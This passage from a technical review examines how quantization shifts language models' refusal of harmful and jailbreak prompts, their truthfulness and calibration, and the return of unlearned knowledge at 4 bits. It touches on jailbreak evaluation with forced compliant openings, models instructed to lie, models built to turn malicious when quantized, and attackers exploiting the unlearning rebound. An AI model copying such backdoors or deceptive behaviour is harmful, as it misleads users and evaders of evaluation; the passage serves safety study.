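| Strongest noise | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |

The weakest noise lowered accuracy about as much as quantization did but raised the first attack success rate by only 4 points, compared with 10 for quantization. This suggests that rounding errors weaken refusal more than random errors do. However, the strongest noise did more harm than quantization on two of the three measures. Liu and colleagues also used the same noise level for every weight, whereas rounding error varies with each block's scale. Their noise therefore differed from the rounding error in both size and pattern.

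Razan and Shivam (2026) came closer to a direct test. According to Kaya, they compared real 4-bit error with noise that had no preferred direction, measuring how strongly the model preferred one first token over another. Real rounding reversed more of these preferences than the noise model predicted. *The Vulnerability Window* reports a similar mismatch for some models used as judges. For a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B judge, the noise model predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did, because rounding reversed decisions whose margins were three to five times the typical noise. The same noise model described reward models well.

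### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya's experiment, from November 2026, tests matched errors on whole replies from Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Kaya used one program, mlx-lm, to convert the main builds from the 16-bit originals and to run them all, so a change of software cannot explain the differences between them. The default 4-bit build uses round-to-nearest in blocks of 64 weights. Kaya wrote down the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data for them, though in a private repository rather than a public registry.

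The models answered in two settings. In the "forced start", they received 562 plainly harmful requests and continued a compliant reply whose first eight tokens came from an abliterated copy of the same model. In the "free start", they received 400 WildJailbreak prompts and wrote the whole reply themselves.

The 8-bit builds served as a null comparison, in which the rate should not change. It did not clearly change in any of them, even though only 8%, 35% and 7% of their forced-start replies matched the original's word for word. The share of labels that changed roughly doubled at 4 bits, from between 3% and 10% to between 8% and 18.5%. Because labels changed even in the 8-bit builds, Kaya counted only a shift in the rate as evidence.

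In the forced start, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2% according to the judge model, a shift of 6.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 9.8). The estimate from human labels was 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4). Kaya had labelled all 101 pairs of replies on which the judge's two labels differed, and found only the 4-bit model's reply harmful in 34 pairs and only the original model's in 9. These pairs account for 4.4 of the 19.4 points. The other 15 come from a random sample of 50 pairs on which the judge's labels agreed. Half of that sample represents 393 prompts, so a single label can move the estimate by almost 3 points, which makes the size of the shift much less certain than its direction.

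The change doesn't depend entirely on forcing the first tokens of the response. With no tokens forced, Qwen2.5-3B complied with 1.6% of the same requests at full precision and 4.3% at 4 bits. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B showed no significant change with eight tokens forced.

In the free start, by contrast, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with the jailbreaks fell from 45.0% at full precision to 34.8% at 4 bits. There were 54 prompts on which only the original complied and 13 on which only the 4-bit build did. Kaya had seen a 14.5-point drop on 200 other prompts and predicted the direction of the effect before running these 400. Qwen3-4B shows why the second set of prompts was necessary. Its compliance rose by 10.0 points on the first set but by only 3.8 on the second, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

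Llama-3.2-3B complied less often, but it did not become better at recognising harm. Its 4-bit build also declined more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% compared with 9.5%, while over-refusal on the plainly worded XSTest prompts barely changed. This suggests that the build became more sensitive to the jailbreak style, although Kaya had not planned the comparison in advance and it rests on 210 prompts. When Kaya began the reply to each harmful jailbreak with "Sure, here is", the drop in compliance almost vanished, so it seems to depend on the model generating its own opening.

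A general loss of ability does not explain the two shifts either. At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B had the smallest likelihood loss of the three models (0.038 per token on harmless replies) but the largest shift on jailbreaks.

### Controls made from the rounding error

For each of the two shifts, Kaya took the 4-bit rounding error, altered it in a controlled way, added the altered error to the original weights and stored the result at 16 bits. The table shows each alteration applied to the example block from the start of the report, whose original weights are 0.70, 0.33, −0.12 and 0.04. The last two columns give the measured shifts in compliance, in points.

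| Version of the error | Example block | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.70, 0.30, −0.10, 0.00 | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Mirror image: every sign reversed | 0.70, 0.36, −0.14, 0.08 | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled within each block, three versions | for example 0.66, 0.33, −0.15, 0.06 | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian noise of the same size, three versions | random | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
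| Half size | 0.70, 0.315, −0.11, 0.02 | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double size | 0.70, 0.27, −0.08, −0.04 | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The unaltered version, which serves as a check on the method, reproduces both shifts without any 4-bit arithmetic, so the shifts come from the weight values and not from the code that runs quantized models.

The Gaussian versions keep only the size of the error in each row of a weight matrix. The shuffled versions also keep the exact set of errors in each block and change only which weight receives which error. If size alone caused the shifts, all six random versions should have moved each model in the same direction as its real build. Instead, they shifted the models in both directions, with an average shift of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B. Neither average differs clearly from zero.

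The mirror image keeps the size of every error and the weight it falls on, and reverses only the direction. It separates two kinds of effect. Let *s*₊ be the shift from the real error and *s*₋ the shift from its mirror image:

part that reverses with the error = (*s*₊ − *s*₋)/2

part that does not = (*s*₊ + *s*₋)/2

A model that became more cautious after any disturbance would shift equally under both, and the reversing part would be zero. With the shifts of the actual 4-bit builds as *s*₊, the reversing part is +4.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.0 for Llama-3.2-3B, both clearly different from zero. The part that doesn't reverse is +1.6 and −3.3 respectively, so up to a third of Llama-3.2-3B's shift may be a general response to disturbance.

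The half-size and double-size versions test whether the effect grows with the size of the error. The relation is close to a straight line from the mirror image to the doubled error. Each addition of the full rounding error raises compliance by 4.6 points in Qwen2.5-3B and lowers it by 7.2 in Llama-3.2-3B. In Llama-3.2-3B, half the rounding error raises perplexity by only about 0.5%, which a routine check would probably miss, but it already lowers compliance with jailbreaks by 5.8 points.

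Kaya calls both shifts "rounding-specific", meaning that the direction of each shift depends on the particular error. The experiment doesn't show that rounding errors as a class are worse than random ones, because a random error of this size can also change refusal substantially. One Gaussian version moved Llama-3.2-3B by 6.5 points, and one shuffled version moved it by 7.3 points in the opposite direction. The six random results for Llama-3.2-3B have a standard deviation of about 5 points. The real build falls outside their range but is only about 1.8 standard deviations from their average, so a seventh random error might have matched it. For Qwen2.5-3B the distance is larger, about 2.8 standard deviations. Kaya's intervals are narrower than this spread suggests because they account for the choice of prompts but not the choice of random errors.

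The shuffled and Gaussian results also differ in Llama-3.2-3B. The shuffled versions average −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, and the Gaussian ones average +2.5. Unlike Gaussian noise, shuffling preserves the average error in each block, so part of the shift may come from the weights in whole blocks being slightly too high or too low, but three versions of each kind are too few to tell.

### Other 4-bit methods and a broken build

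Kaya then tried other quantization methods on the same two combinations of model and setting.

| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default round-to-nearest | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | excluded | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B but not the one in Llama-3.2-3B, and Q4_K_M reproduced neither. The extra half bit doesn't explain the Q4_K_M result in Qwen2.5-3B, because an mlx-lm build that also used 5.00 bits per weight still shifted by 4.1 points. Q4_K_M changed individual replies, with churn of 15.8% and 11.5%, but the changes nearly cancelled out. Kaya made the Q4_K_M files without an importance matrix, so the result may not hold for the many downloadable files that use one.

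MXFP4 is harder to reconcile with Kaya's account. Its errors in Llama-3.2-3B are almost unrelated to those of the default build. The median cosine between the two across the weight matrices is 0.07, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. If only the shared part of the error mattered, the straight-line relation would predict a drop of less than one point, but the actual drop was 16.0 points. Either MXFP4's errors happen to change refusal in the same direction through a different mechanism, or Llama-3.2-3B tends to become more cautious under several kinds of rounding, which would be consistent with the shuffled results.

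The GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B was broken. Its likelihood loss was 9.3 per token, compared with 0.08 for AWQ, so its perplexity was more than 11,000 times the original's. Storing some layers at 6 bits did not repair it, and Kaya left it out of every analysis. An audit without a quality check could easily misread such a build. A keyword search would find few refusals in its gibberish, which would look like a collapse in safety, while a judge looking for harmful content would find little, which would look like an improvement.

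Refusal rates can also miss narrow faults. Quantizing Qwen2.5-3B to MXFP4 barely changed its forced-start rate, but the quantized model failed to stop and invented the user's next message in 10.5% of its replies to harmless prompts. The fault persisted when Kaya expanded the weights back to 16 bits, so it came from the rounded values.

### Random sampling and unstable refusals

Kaya's main tests always took the most probable next token, but chat programs usually pick at random among likely tokens. A seed makes those random choices repeatable. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four full-precision models under 20 combinations of temperature and seed. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts produced a refusal in some combinations and compliance in others. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a higher temperature always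 raised the average harmfulness of Llama-based models but had no clear effect on Mistral-based ones.

This instability can hide a quantization effect or be mistaken for one. When Kaya sampled twice from the same original in the forced start, the labels differed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. Labels from an original and its 4-bit build differed only slightly more often, on 18.1% and 19.4% of prompts. In that setting, the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B behaved much like another sample from the original, but repeated runs of the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B varied more on individual prompts than repeated runs of its original.

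Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models at three precisions and six temperatures, and had six judge models label about 322,000 replies. Quantization to 4 bits with AWQ left the attack success rate unchanged or lowered it in seven of the nine models. The clearest increase, from 18.5% to 36.0%, was in SmolLM3-3B, which was already the least safe model at full precision. Temperature affected consistency more than the average attack success rate. In vulnerable models, the rate of flipped decisions reached 53.0% at the highest temperature, even when the attack success rate changed only modestly. Quantization and temperature did not reinforce each other, and their combined effect was mostly smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The study can't separate the effect of the number of bits from that of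 the quantization method, because the 8-bit models used GPTQ and the 4-bit models used AWQ.

Flips that leave an average unchanged also occur outside refusal. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) describes them in multiple-choice tests, where quantization mostly changed answers that the original model had barely preferred. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) studied 50 quantized models and found that up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased with no change in the overall bias score. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) measures how strongly flips concentrate on uncertain decisions. In one decision model, 90% of the flips under Q4_K_M occurred on the 16.3% of questions where the original gave its top answer a probability below 0.7.

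### How far this explains the conflicting audits

Kaya's results explain part of the disagreement. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreaks fell by as much as 16.0 points or rose by as much as 2.5, depending on the 4-bit build. An audit that used only Q4_K_M would find no clear effect, while one that used only MXFP4 would find a much more cautious model. The test setting matters as much. The default 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B complied more often than the original model in the forced start but showed no clear change on jailbreaks (an estimated −2.3 points).

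The largest reported drops in refusal need another explanation. In Kadadekar's audit, AWQ and GPTQ builds changed refusal by up to 57 points, as scored by the judge model, whereas even doubling the rounding error changed refusal in Kaya's models by no more than 18 points. Some of the audited models may be more fragile than Kaya's, but the change of software in the audit could also account for part of the gap.

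Different quantization methods tend to make large errors on the same passages of text. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The errors that two methods made on the same passages of web text had an average correlation of 0.82. This need not conflict with Kaya's findings, because Chang and colleagues measured the size of the errors on each passage, not their effect on the model's decisions. Two methods could affect the same refusals, with one making them more likely and the other less likely.

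Kaya tested only three models, each with 3 to 4 billion weights, so the results cannot show how common these shifts are or whether they shrink in larger models. Kaya ran the full set of controls on only two of the six combinations of model and setting, chosen because the 4-bit build had shifted there. Choosing the most extreme cases makes real rounding error look more unusual, compared with random error, than it may be in general. The only other combination with any controls was Qwen3-4B with the forced start. There, the mirror image and three random versions all stayed within 1.1 points of the original, so some models may hardly respond to errors of this size. The controls also treat the error in the whole model as a single unit, so they cannot show whether a few layers produce most of the effect.

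## Truthfulness, hallucination and calibration at low bit widths

Quantization could contribute to a model's wrong answers by damaging its knowledge of a fact, by changing what it writes while leaving the knowledge intact, or by making it more or less sure of an answer than it should be. A single benchmark score often mixes these effects.

### Knowing, saying and being confident

To test a model's knowledge, researchers usually show it a statement or a list of answers and compare the probabilities it assigns to them. They can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether a statement is true. Neither method requires the model to produce the fact unaided. A model might rank Canberra above three other cities as the capital of Australia but write "Sydney" when asked an open question. In free-generation tests, the model writes its own answer,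 and a human or a judge model decides whether it is true. A hallucination is a fluent statement without factual support.

A model's confidence is usually the probability it gives to its own answer. Calibration is how well that confidence matches how often the model is right. (The word has a different meaning in "calibration data", the sample text that GPTQ and AWQ use.) The most common measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

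ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub>/*N*) × |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|

Here *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 80% confidence and six are correct. Its accuracy is 60%, so the gap is 20 points. If these are its only answers, the ECE is 0.20. If it gives ten more answers at 60% confidence and seven are correct, the second gap is 10 points and the ECE over all twenty answers is 0.15. ECE counts overconfidence and underconfidence equally. A variant called adaptive calibration error puts the same number of answers in every group.

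A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't separate correct answers from wrong ones. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. AUROC measures how well confidence separates the two. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation.

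### True and false statements

Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, tested whether seven chat models with 7 to 72 billion weights could still tell true statements from false ones after quantization. All seven had a 4-bit AWQ version, the four smaller ones also had a GPTQ version, and five had 2-bit versions made with AQLM or AQLM-PV, which adds further tuning to AQLM.

The statements covered the locations of cities, Spanish vocabulary, chemical symbols, classes of animals, the home countries of inventors and assorted scientific facts. Each topic had plain statements, statements negated with "not", and pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". Another set contained 4,450 common-sense claims, some ambiguous or controversial. The models had to answer "True" or "False". The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

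| Model and build | Bits | Plain | Negated | "And" | "Or" | Common-sense claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 16 | 97.2 | 93.2 | 95.0 | 55.9 | 77.0 |
| AWQ | 4 | 95.1 | 91.8 | 90.4 | 54.6 | 76.0 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 96.8 | 93.4 | 94.9 | 59.4 | 74.9 |
| AQLM-PV 1×16 | 2 | 85.1 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 48.8 | 75.9 |
| AQLM-PV 2×8 | 2 | 68.5 | 49.4 | 81.1 | 63.5 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 16 | 96.3 | 93.3 | 91.8 | 58.2 | 78.5 |
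| AWQ | 4 | 94.1 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 41.6 | 70.4 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 95.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 55.4 | 78.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, original | 16 | 98.0 | 97.2 | 96.7 | 90.2 | 79.3 |
| AWQ | 4 | 97.6 | 96.3 | 95.6 | 86.3 | 74.9 |
| AQLM-PV 1×16 | 2 | 97.2 | 94.8 | 93.4 | 84.0 | 75.4 |

At 4 bits, accuracy on plain and negated statements changed by less than 3 points in every model. The main exception was the AWQ build of Qwen2.5-14B, which lost 18 points on "and" statements and 17 on "or" statements, while the GPTQ build of the same model barely changed. Qwen published both builds itself, so even the original developer's builds can have such faults.

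Fu and colleagues report losses of up to 40% at 2 bits, but their table and text disagree about which build of Llama-3.1-8B lost more. In the table, the 2×8 build, which combines two smaller codebooks, fell from 93.2% to 49.4% on negated statements, no better than guessing. The 1×16 build, which looks up weights in one large codebook, lost about 1 point. In the text, they attribute the losses to the 1×16 build and say the 2×8 build reduces them. A 2×8 build of a Mistral model fell from 86.2% to 52.7% on the same test, which suggests that the table is right and that they swapped the two formats in the text.

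The 2×8 build of Llama probably retains some of the facts it gets wrong, and part of its accuracy loss seems to come from how it turns those facts into a "True" or "False" answer. It scored 81.1% on "and" statements but only 68.5% on plain ones. An "and" statement requires a model to assess two facts of the same kind, so missing knowledge alone should make these statements harder. However, the two sets may weight the topics differently.

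Larger models kept more of their accuracy at 2 bits. In the same 1×16 format, Llama-3.1-70B lost less than 1 point on plain statements, while the 8-billion-weight model lost 12. Accuracy fell more on harder logic, even at the larger size. A 2-bit build of the earlier Llama-3-70B dropped from 91.4% to 68.8% on "or" statements. Most of the models with 14 billion weights or fewer already did poorly on "or" statements at full precision, so their low scores after quantization are weak evidence of its effect.

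### Instructions to lie, and what the model represents internally

Fu and colleagues also placed instructions before the statements, telling the model to be honest, to judge neutrally or to lie. They wrote one instruction of each kind and had GPT-4o rephrase it five times, for 18 in total. With the honest and neutral instructions, models gave stable, mostly accurate answers. With the deceptive ones, accuracy varied widely and models often gave false answers.

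The deceptive instructions had the same effect at full precision, 4 bits and 2 bits, although the paper's abstract presents this effect as a weakness of quantized models. A model that calls a true statement false after being told to lie is following its instructions. The experiment shows that a prompt's wording can override a model's knowledge, but it gives no clear evidence that quantization makes this easier.

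Fu and colleagues tested whether the models still represented the truth while answering falsely. They recorded activations at the last token before each answer and trained a linear classifier for every layer to distinguish true statements from false ones. They trained each classifier on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it couldn't succeed by memorising one subject. In the upper layers of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy approached 100% for both the original model and the AWQ version, under both honest and deceptive instructions. The activations for true and false statements were somewhat further apart in the original than in the AWQ version, and further apart under an honest instruction than under a deceptive one.

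Fu and colleagues say the model internally "knows" the truth, by which they mean only that it has features a linear classifier can use to separate true statements from false ones. The classifier's success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it when choosing an answer. The comparison also used a 4-bit build that had lost little accuracy, so it can't show whether the failing 2×8 build still represents the facts.

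Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, applied probes to three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, all in the 4-bit NF4 format. A linear probe on the best layer separated true from false answers with an AUROC between 0.904 and 1.000 across four test sets. TruthfulQA was the hardest, at 0.904 to 0.915. Methods based on disagreement among several sampled replies never exceeded 0.541, but they measured variation in the model's own replies, while the probes were given the particular answer to be judged.

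These results show that probes work well on NF4 builds, but not how NF4 changed the models, because Aiersilan compared the results with published figures for similar models instead of running the same probes at full precision. We therefore can't tell whether the originals would have scored 0.95 on TruthfulQA, which would mean quantization made the signal less clear, or 0.91, which would mean it changed nothing. The test sets also supplied the answers, so the probes detected falsehoods given to the model, which may be easier to detect than its own errors.

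### TruthfulQA in multiple choice and free generation

TruthfulQA's 817 questions come in two versions. In the multiple-choice version, the MC2 score compares the probability the model gives to the correct answers with the probability it gives to the incorrect ones. In the other version, the model writes its own reply. Fu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each reply twice, once for truth and once for informativeness. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative.

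| Llama-3.1-8B build | Bits | MC2 | Truthful replies | Informative replies | Product of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 58.7 | 60.1% | 27.5% | 16.5% |
| AWQ | 4 | 56.5 | 59.6% | 23.3% | 13.9% |
| GPTQ | 4 | 56.7 | 59.2% | 23.7% | 14.1% |
| AQLM-PV 1×16 | 2 | 51.7 | 59.7% | 44.2% | 26.4% |
| AQLM-PV 2×8 | 2 | 49.5 | 56.2% | 29.1% | 16.4% |

The 1×16 build scores 7 points below the original on the multiple-choice version. In the written version, its replies are truthful almost as often as the original's and far more informative, so its combined score is nearly 10 points higher. A reader who saw only the combined score would conclude that 2-bit quantization had improved the model.

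The combined score is misleading because it multiplies two overall rates instead of counting the replies that are both true and informative. Given those rates, the share of such replies could be anywhere from 4% to 44% for the 1×16 build and from zero to 27% for the original. The prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. The 2-bit build may have scored higher on informativeness because it followed that instruction less often, giving more answers with less caution but no more knowledge.

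The two versions give more similar results at 4 bits. In both Llama-3.1-8B builds, MC2 fell by about 2 points and the truthful share of written replies fell by less than 1 point, a drop well within the margin of error. In Llama-2-13B, MC2 fell by between 1 and 3.5 points and the truthful share fell by a little over 3 points.

Fu and colleagues recovered much of the multiple-choice loss with DoLa, a decoding method that contrasts the predictions of different layers. DoLa shrank the gap on MC2 from 7 points to 2, with the original scoring 66.5 and the 1×16 build 64.4. This fits the view that low-bit quantization disturbs how a model ranks answers more than it erases what the model has learned, but a scoring method that raises every build to about the same score could also hide real differences.

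Even at 4 bits, the sample text used for quantization can matter more than the average loss. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, quantized eight models with AWQ, using four different sets of sample text. Averaged over the models, accuracy on TruthfulQA ranged from 53.3% with Wikipedia text to 48.4% with a mixture that was half questions on which the original model was uncertain. Builds made with that mixture agreed best with the original model on a different task, judging whether a question is answerable.

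The 51-build audit by Kadadekar also included TruthfulQA, but it supports only weak conclusions about truthfulness. Each build was tested on only 50 questions, so its score has a margin of error of up to 14 points either way, and the paper reports no TruthfulQA scores for individual builds. The two judge models also agreed on only 73.8% of TruthfulQA labels, compared with 91.1% for AdvBench requests and 98.0% for the bias questions. With that much disagreement, the choice of judge could easily affect scores more than a change of a few points between builds.

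### Truthfulness compared with general ability

Truthfulness, as measured by multiple-choice tests, doesn't seem to fall faster than general ability. Kurt tested both on the same builds of Llama-3.1-8B. In the smallest 3-bit format, Q3_K_S, the TruthfulQA MC2 score fell from 54.8 to 54.1, while accuracy fell from 77.6% to 68.3% on school mathematics, from 63.5% to 59.3% on a broad knowledge test, and from 78.9% to 73.9% on instruction-following. In the larger Q3_K_L format, the TruthfulQA score was the same as the original model's, but mathematics was still down by more than 3 points.

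The comparison exaggerates the difference because the scales have different floors. A model that can't do arithmetic scores close to zero on school mathematics, while one that spreads its probability over the TruthfulQA answers without regard to truth still gets credit for the share that falls on the correct ones. A TruthfulQA score that starts at 54.8 therefore has less room to fall. A stable TruthfulQA score is also weak evidence that a quantized model is safe in other ways, since even models deliberately built to turn malicious when quantized can score normally on it.

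Tests of general knowledge show a similar gap between recognising an answer and producing it, but in the opposite direction to the TruthfulQA results. *Any-Rate* (2026), which presents a method for running one stored model at several bit widths, reports that Llama-3.1-8B scored lower at 2 bits than at 2.5. Its accuracy fell from 42.2% to 20.5% on TriviaQA, where the model must supply the answer itself, and from 71.4% to 61.4% on HellaSwag, where it picks the most sensible of four endings. Guessing would score 25% on HellaSwag, so the model lost about a fifth of its advantage over chance there, compared with half of its TriviaQA score.

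Quantization therefore looks worse in free generation when the model has to name a specific fact, but it may look harmless when a vague or evasive reply counts as truthful. A multiple-choice score can't replace either kind of free-generation test. Testing whether a quantized model will invent facts requires asking it open questions and counting wrong answers separately from refusals.

Counting invented software packages is a more direct way to measure hallucination, because a package either exists or doesn't. Invented names are also a security risk, since an attacker can publish malicious software under a name that models tend to invent. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) measured how often Qwen models invented package names when writing shell commands. For a model with half a billion weights, the rate on questions from the programming site Stack Overflow rose from 40.6% at full precision to 43.0%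 at 8 bits. The study found much larger increases at 4 bits, which it calls "often catastrophic". A model this small, with such a high rate before quantization, is a poor guide to larger ones, but the study found an increase in every size it tested.

### Calibration after quantization

An early study of confidence, *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (Proskurina, Brun and colleagues, 2024), tested 4-bit GPTQ on models from the BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and first LLaMA families, using six commonsense benchmarks. On HellaSwag, the average probability given to the true answer fell by 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points in all four models with about 7 billion weights. LLaMA-7B changed most, from 56.8% to 53.7%, and its calibration error rose from about 38% to 42%. Probabilities shifted more on questions where the original model had been unsure, much as weakly held refusals are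 the most likely to break.

These models were badly calibrated before quantization. On HellaSwag, they were about 95% confident in their wrong answers both at full precision and after quantization. Quantization added only a little to the calibration error, and not in every case. On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, for example, the error fell by about 3 points in the smallest BLOOM and OPT models.

Later studies found small changes in both directions. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) tested five models with roughly 3 to 7 billion weights at 4 and 8 bits. The 4-bit versions tended to be slightly less confident than the originals, with occasional drops of 10 points or more on some tasks. Calibration error tended to fall in Mistral-7B and to stay level or rise in the two Qwen models. Singh and Sajjad conclude that the effect on calibration is generally minor.

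In tests by Yang and colleagues, quantization reduced accuracy more consistently than it worsened calibration. The tests covered eight models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights on nine benchmarks, or 72 combinations. NF4 reduced accuracy in 84.7% of them and increased calibration error in 66.7%. GPTQ with Wikipedia sample text reduced accuracy in 76.4% and increased calibration error in 58.3%. The average change in expected calibration error was small, ranging from a fall of 0.009 to a rise of 0.015 depending on the method and the set of benchmarks.

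Quantization can make a model less accurate but better calibrated. The model in the earlier example was 80% confident and 60% accurate. If quantization lowers its confidence to 70% and its accuracy to 55%, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 15, even though more of its answers are wrong. An improvement in ECE should therefore always be read alongside accuracy.

Many users care more about whether a model's confidence still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. On the six answerable multiple-choice benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used, the full-precision models averaged 84.2% confidence when right and 70.7% when wrong. Under NF4 the figures were 83.5% and 71.0%, so the gap shrank from 13.5 to 12.5 points. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) gave Llama-3-8B the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and in the 5-bit format Q5_K_M.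 In four subject areas, the AUROC of the model's confidence lay between 0.64 and 0.68 at 16 bits and between 0.62 and 0.71 at 5 bits. Confidence was only a modest guide to correctness, and about equally good in both versions.

Cacioli's title refers to a different measure, the M-ratio, which divides a model's ability to judge its own answers by a measure of how well it performs the task. For questions on arts and literature, the M-ratio fell from 1.54 at 16 bits to 0.61 at 5 bits, although the AUROC was slightly higher at 5 bits. The divisor was small enough to make the ratio unstable. Cacioli therefore recommends AUROC when a model may be tested in one format and used in another.

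These averages come from tests in which every question has an answer. Yang and colleagues also had the models decide whether questions about a passage were "answerable" or "unanswerable" from that passage. An assistant that reads documents has to make this decision before replying. Models quantized by GPTQ with Wikipedia as the sample text matched the original models' decisions only 74.5% of the time. Using sample text weighted towards questions on which the original model was uncertain raised this to 85.0%.

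One small model, Llama-3.2-1B, accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. Excluding it raises agreement under the better sample text from 85.0% to 93.6%, which implies that its quantized build agreed with the original on only about 24% of decisions. The share of questions the model called answerable must also have shifted by more than 70 points. Software that uses the model to decide when to stay silent would behave almost the opposite way after switching from the original to this build.

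## Unlearned knowledge that returns after quantization

Quantization can also restore knowledge that training had removed. Machine unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as a copyrighted book, personal data or hazardous facts, while leaving the rest intact. Ideally, the resulting model behaves as if it was never trained on that material. Retraining without the material would achieve this, but it costs too much for a large model, so developers adjust the existing weights. If rounding erases those adjustments, a model that passes a test of forgetting at full precision can fail it at 4 bits.

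### From 21% to 83%

In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this on recent BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels, two collections of text from the MUSE benchmark. For each, they took a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the text and tried to make the model forget it.

The experiments used two basic unlearning methods. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, making the unwanted text less probable. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the text as examples of bad answers and limits how far the model drifts from the original. With either method alone, the model scored zero on the knowledge it was supposed to keep. The main experiments therefore added either ordinary training on the material to be kept ("retain training") or a penalty for changing the model's predictions on it.

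One test gave the model the start of a passage and scored how closely its continuation matched the original. Another scored its answers to questions about the text. Each score runs from 0 to 100, and the table shows their sum.

| Model | News, full precision | News, 4 bits | Books, full precision | Books, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 122.3 | 88.6 | 159.2 | 122.1 |
| Never trained on the text | 53.9 | 54.5 | 43.2 | 37.7 |
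| Gradient ascent, retain training | 28.9 | 75.1 | 2.9 | 51.6 |
| Gradient ascent, prediction penalty | 41.2 | 84.7 | 28.1 | 110.2 |
| NPO, retain training | 46.4 | 84.6 | 13.8 | 97.9 |
| NPO, prediction penalty | 53.2 | 87.8 | 26.1 | 105.1 |

Zhang and colleagues report that unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Pooling the two collections in the table and dividing by the original model's score at the same precision gives both figures. Quantization lowered the original model's score by a quarter, so the 4-bit percentage has a smaller denominator. Measured against the full-precision original, the unlearned models kept 62% at 4 bits.

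Unlearning should also be judged against a model never trained on the text, rather than against a score of zero. Such a model can guess some answers and some of the wording, so it still reaches 34% of the original model's score at full precision and 44% at 4 bits. The unlearned models scored below this baseline at full precision, but nearly twice as high as the baseline at 4 bits.

General damage from quantization can't explain the rebound, because the 4-bit models usually did better on the material they were supposed to keep. On news, the model unlearned by gradient ascent with retain training rose from 34.2 to 47.7 on this material, close to the 48.2 of the quantized original model. It had largely reverted to its state before unlearning. At 8 bits, the scores stayed close to those at full precision.

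### Why a small change can vanish

Safeguards and low learning rates keep the weights close to their original values. In the four-weight block at the start of the report, moving a weight from 0.33 to 0.31 has no effect on the 4-bit copy, because both values round to 0.3. If this happens to most weights, the quantized unlearned model is nearly the same as the quantized original, which still contains the text. (An attacker can exploit the same fact deliberately.)

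At 8 bits, the steps in that block shrink from 0.1 to about 0.0055. The original 0.33 is then stored as 60 and the new 0.31 as 56, so the change survives.

In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) reproduced the rebound on the news articles. Their version of gradient ascent with retain training cut the continuation score to zero at full precision, but the score rose to 24.4 at 4 bits, compared with 36.2 for the quantized original. They also found that unlearning changed the weights by only about 0.00003 on average and left 83% of them unchanged. At 4 bits, at least 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same value as before unlearning.

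But about 99% of weights also stayed in the same interval at 8 bits, where Zhang and colleagues had found that forgetting persists. That share therefore can't be the whole explanation.

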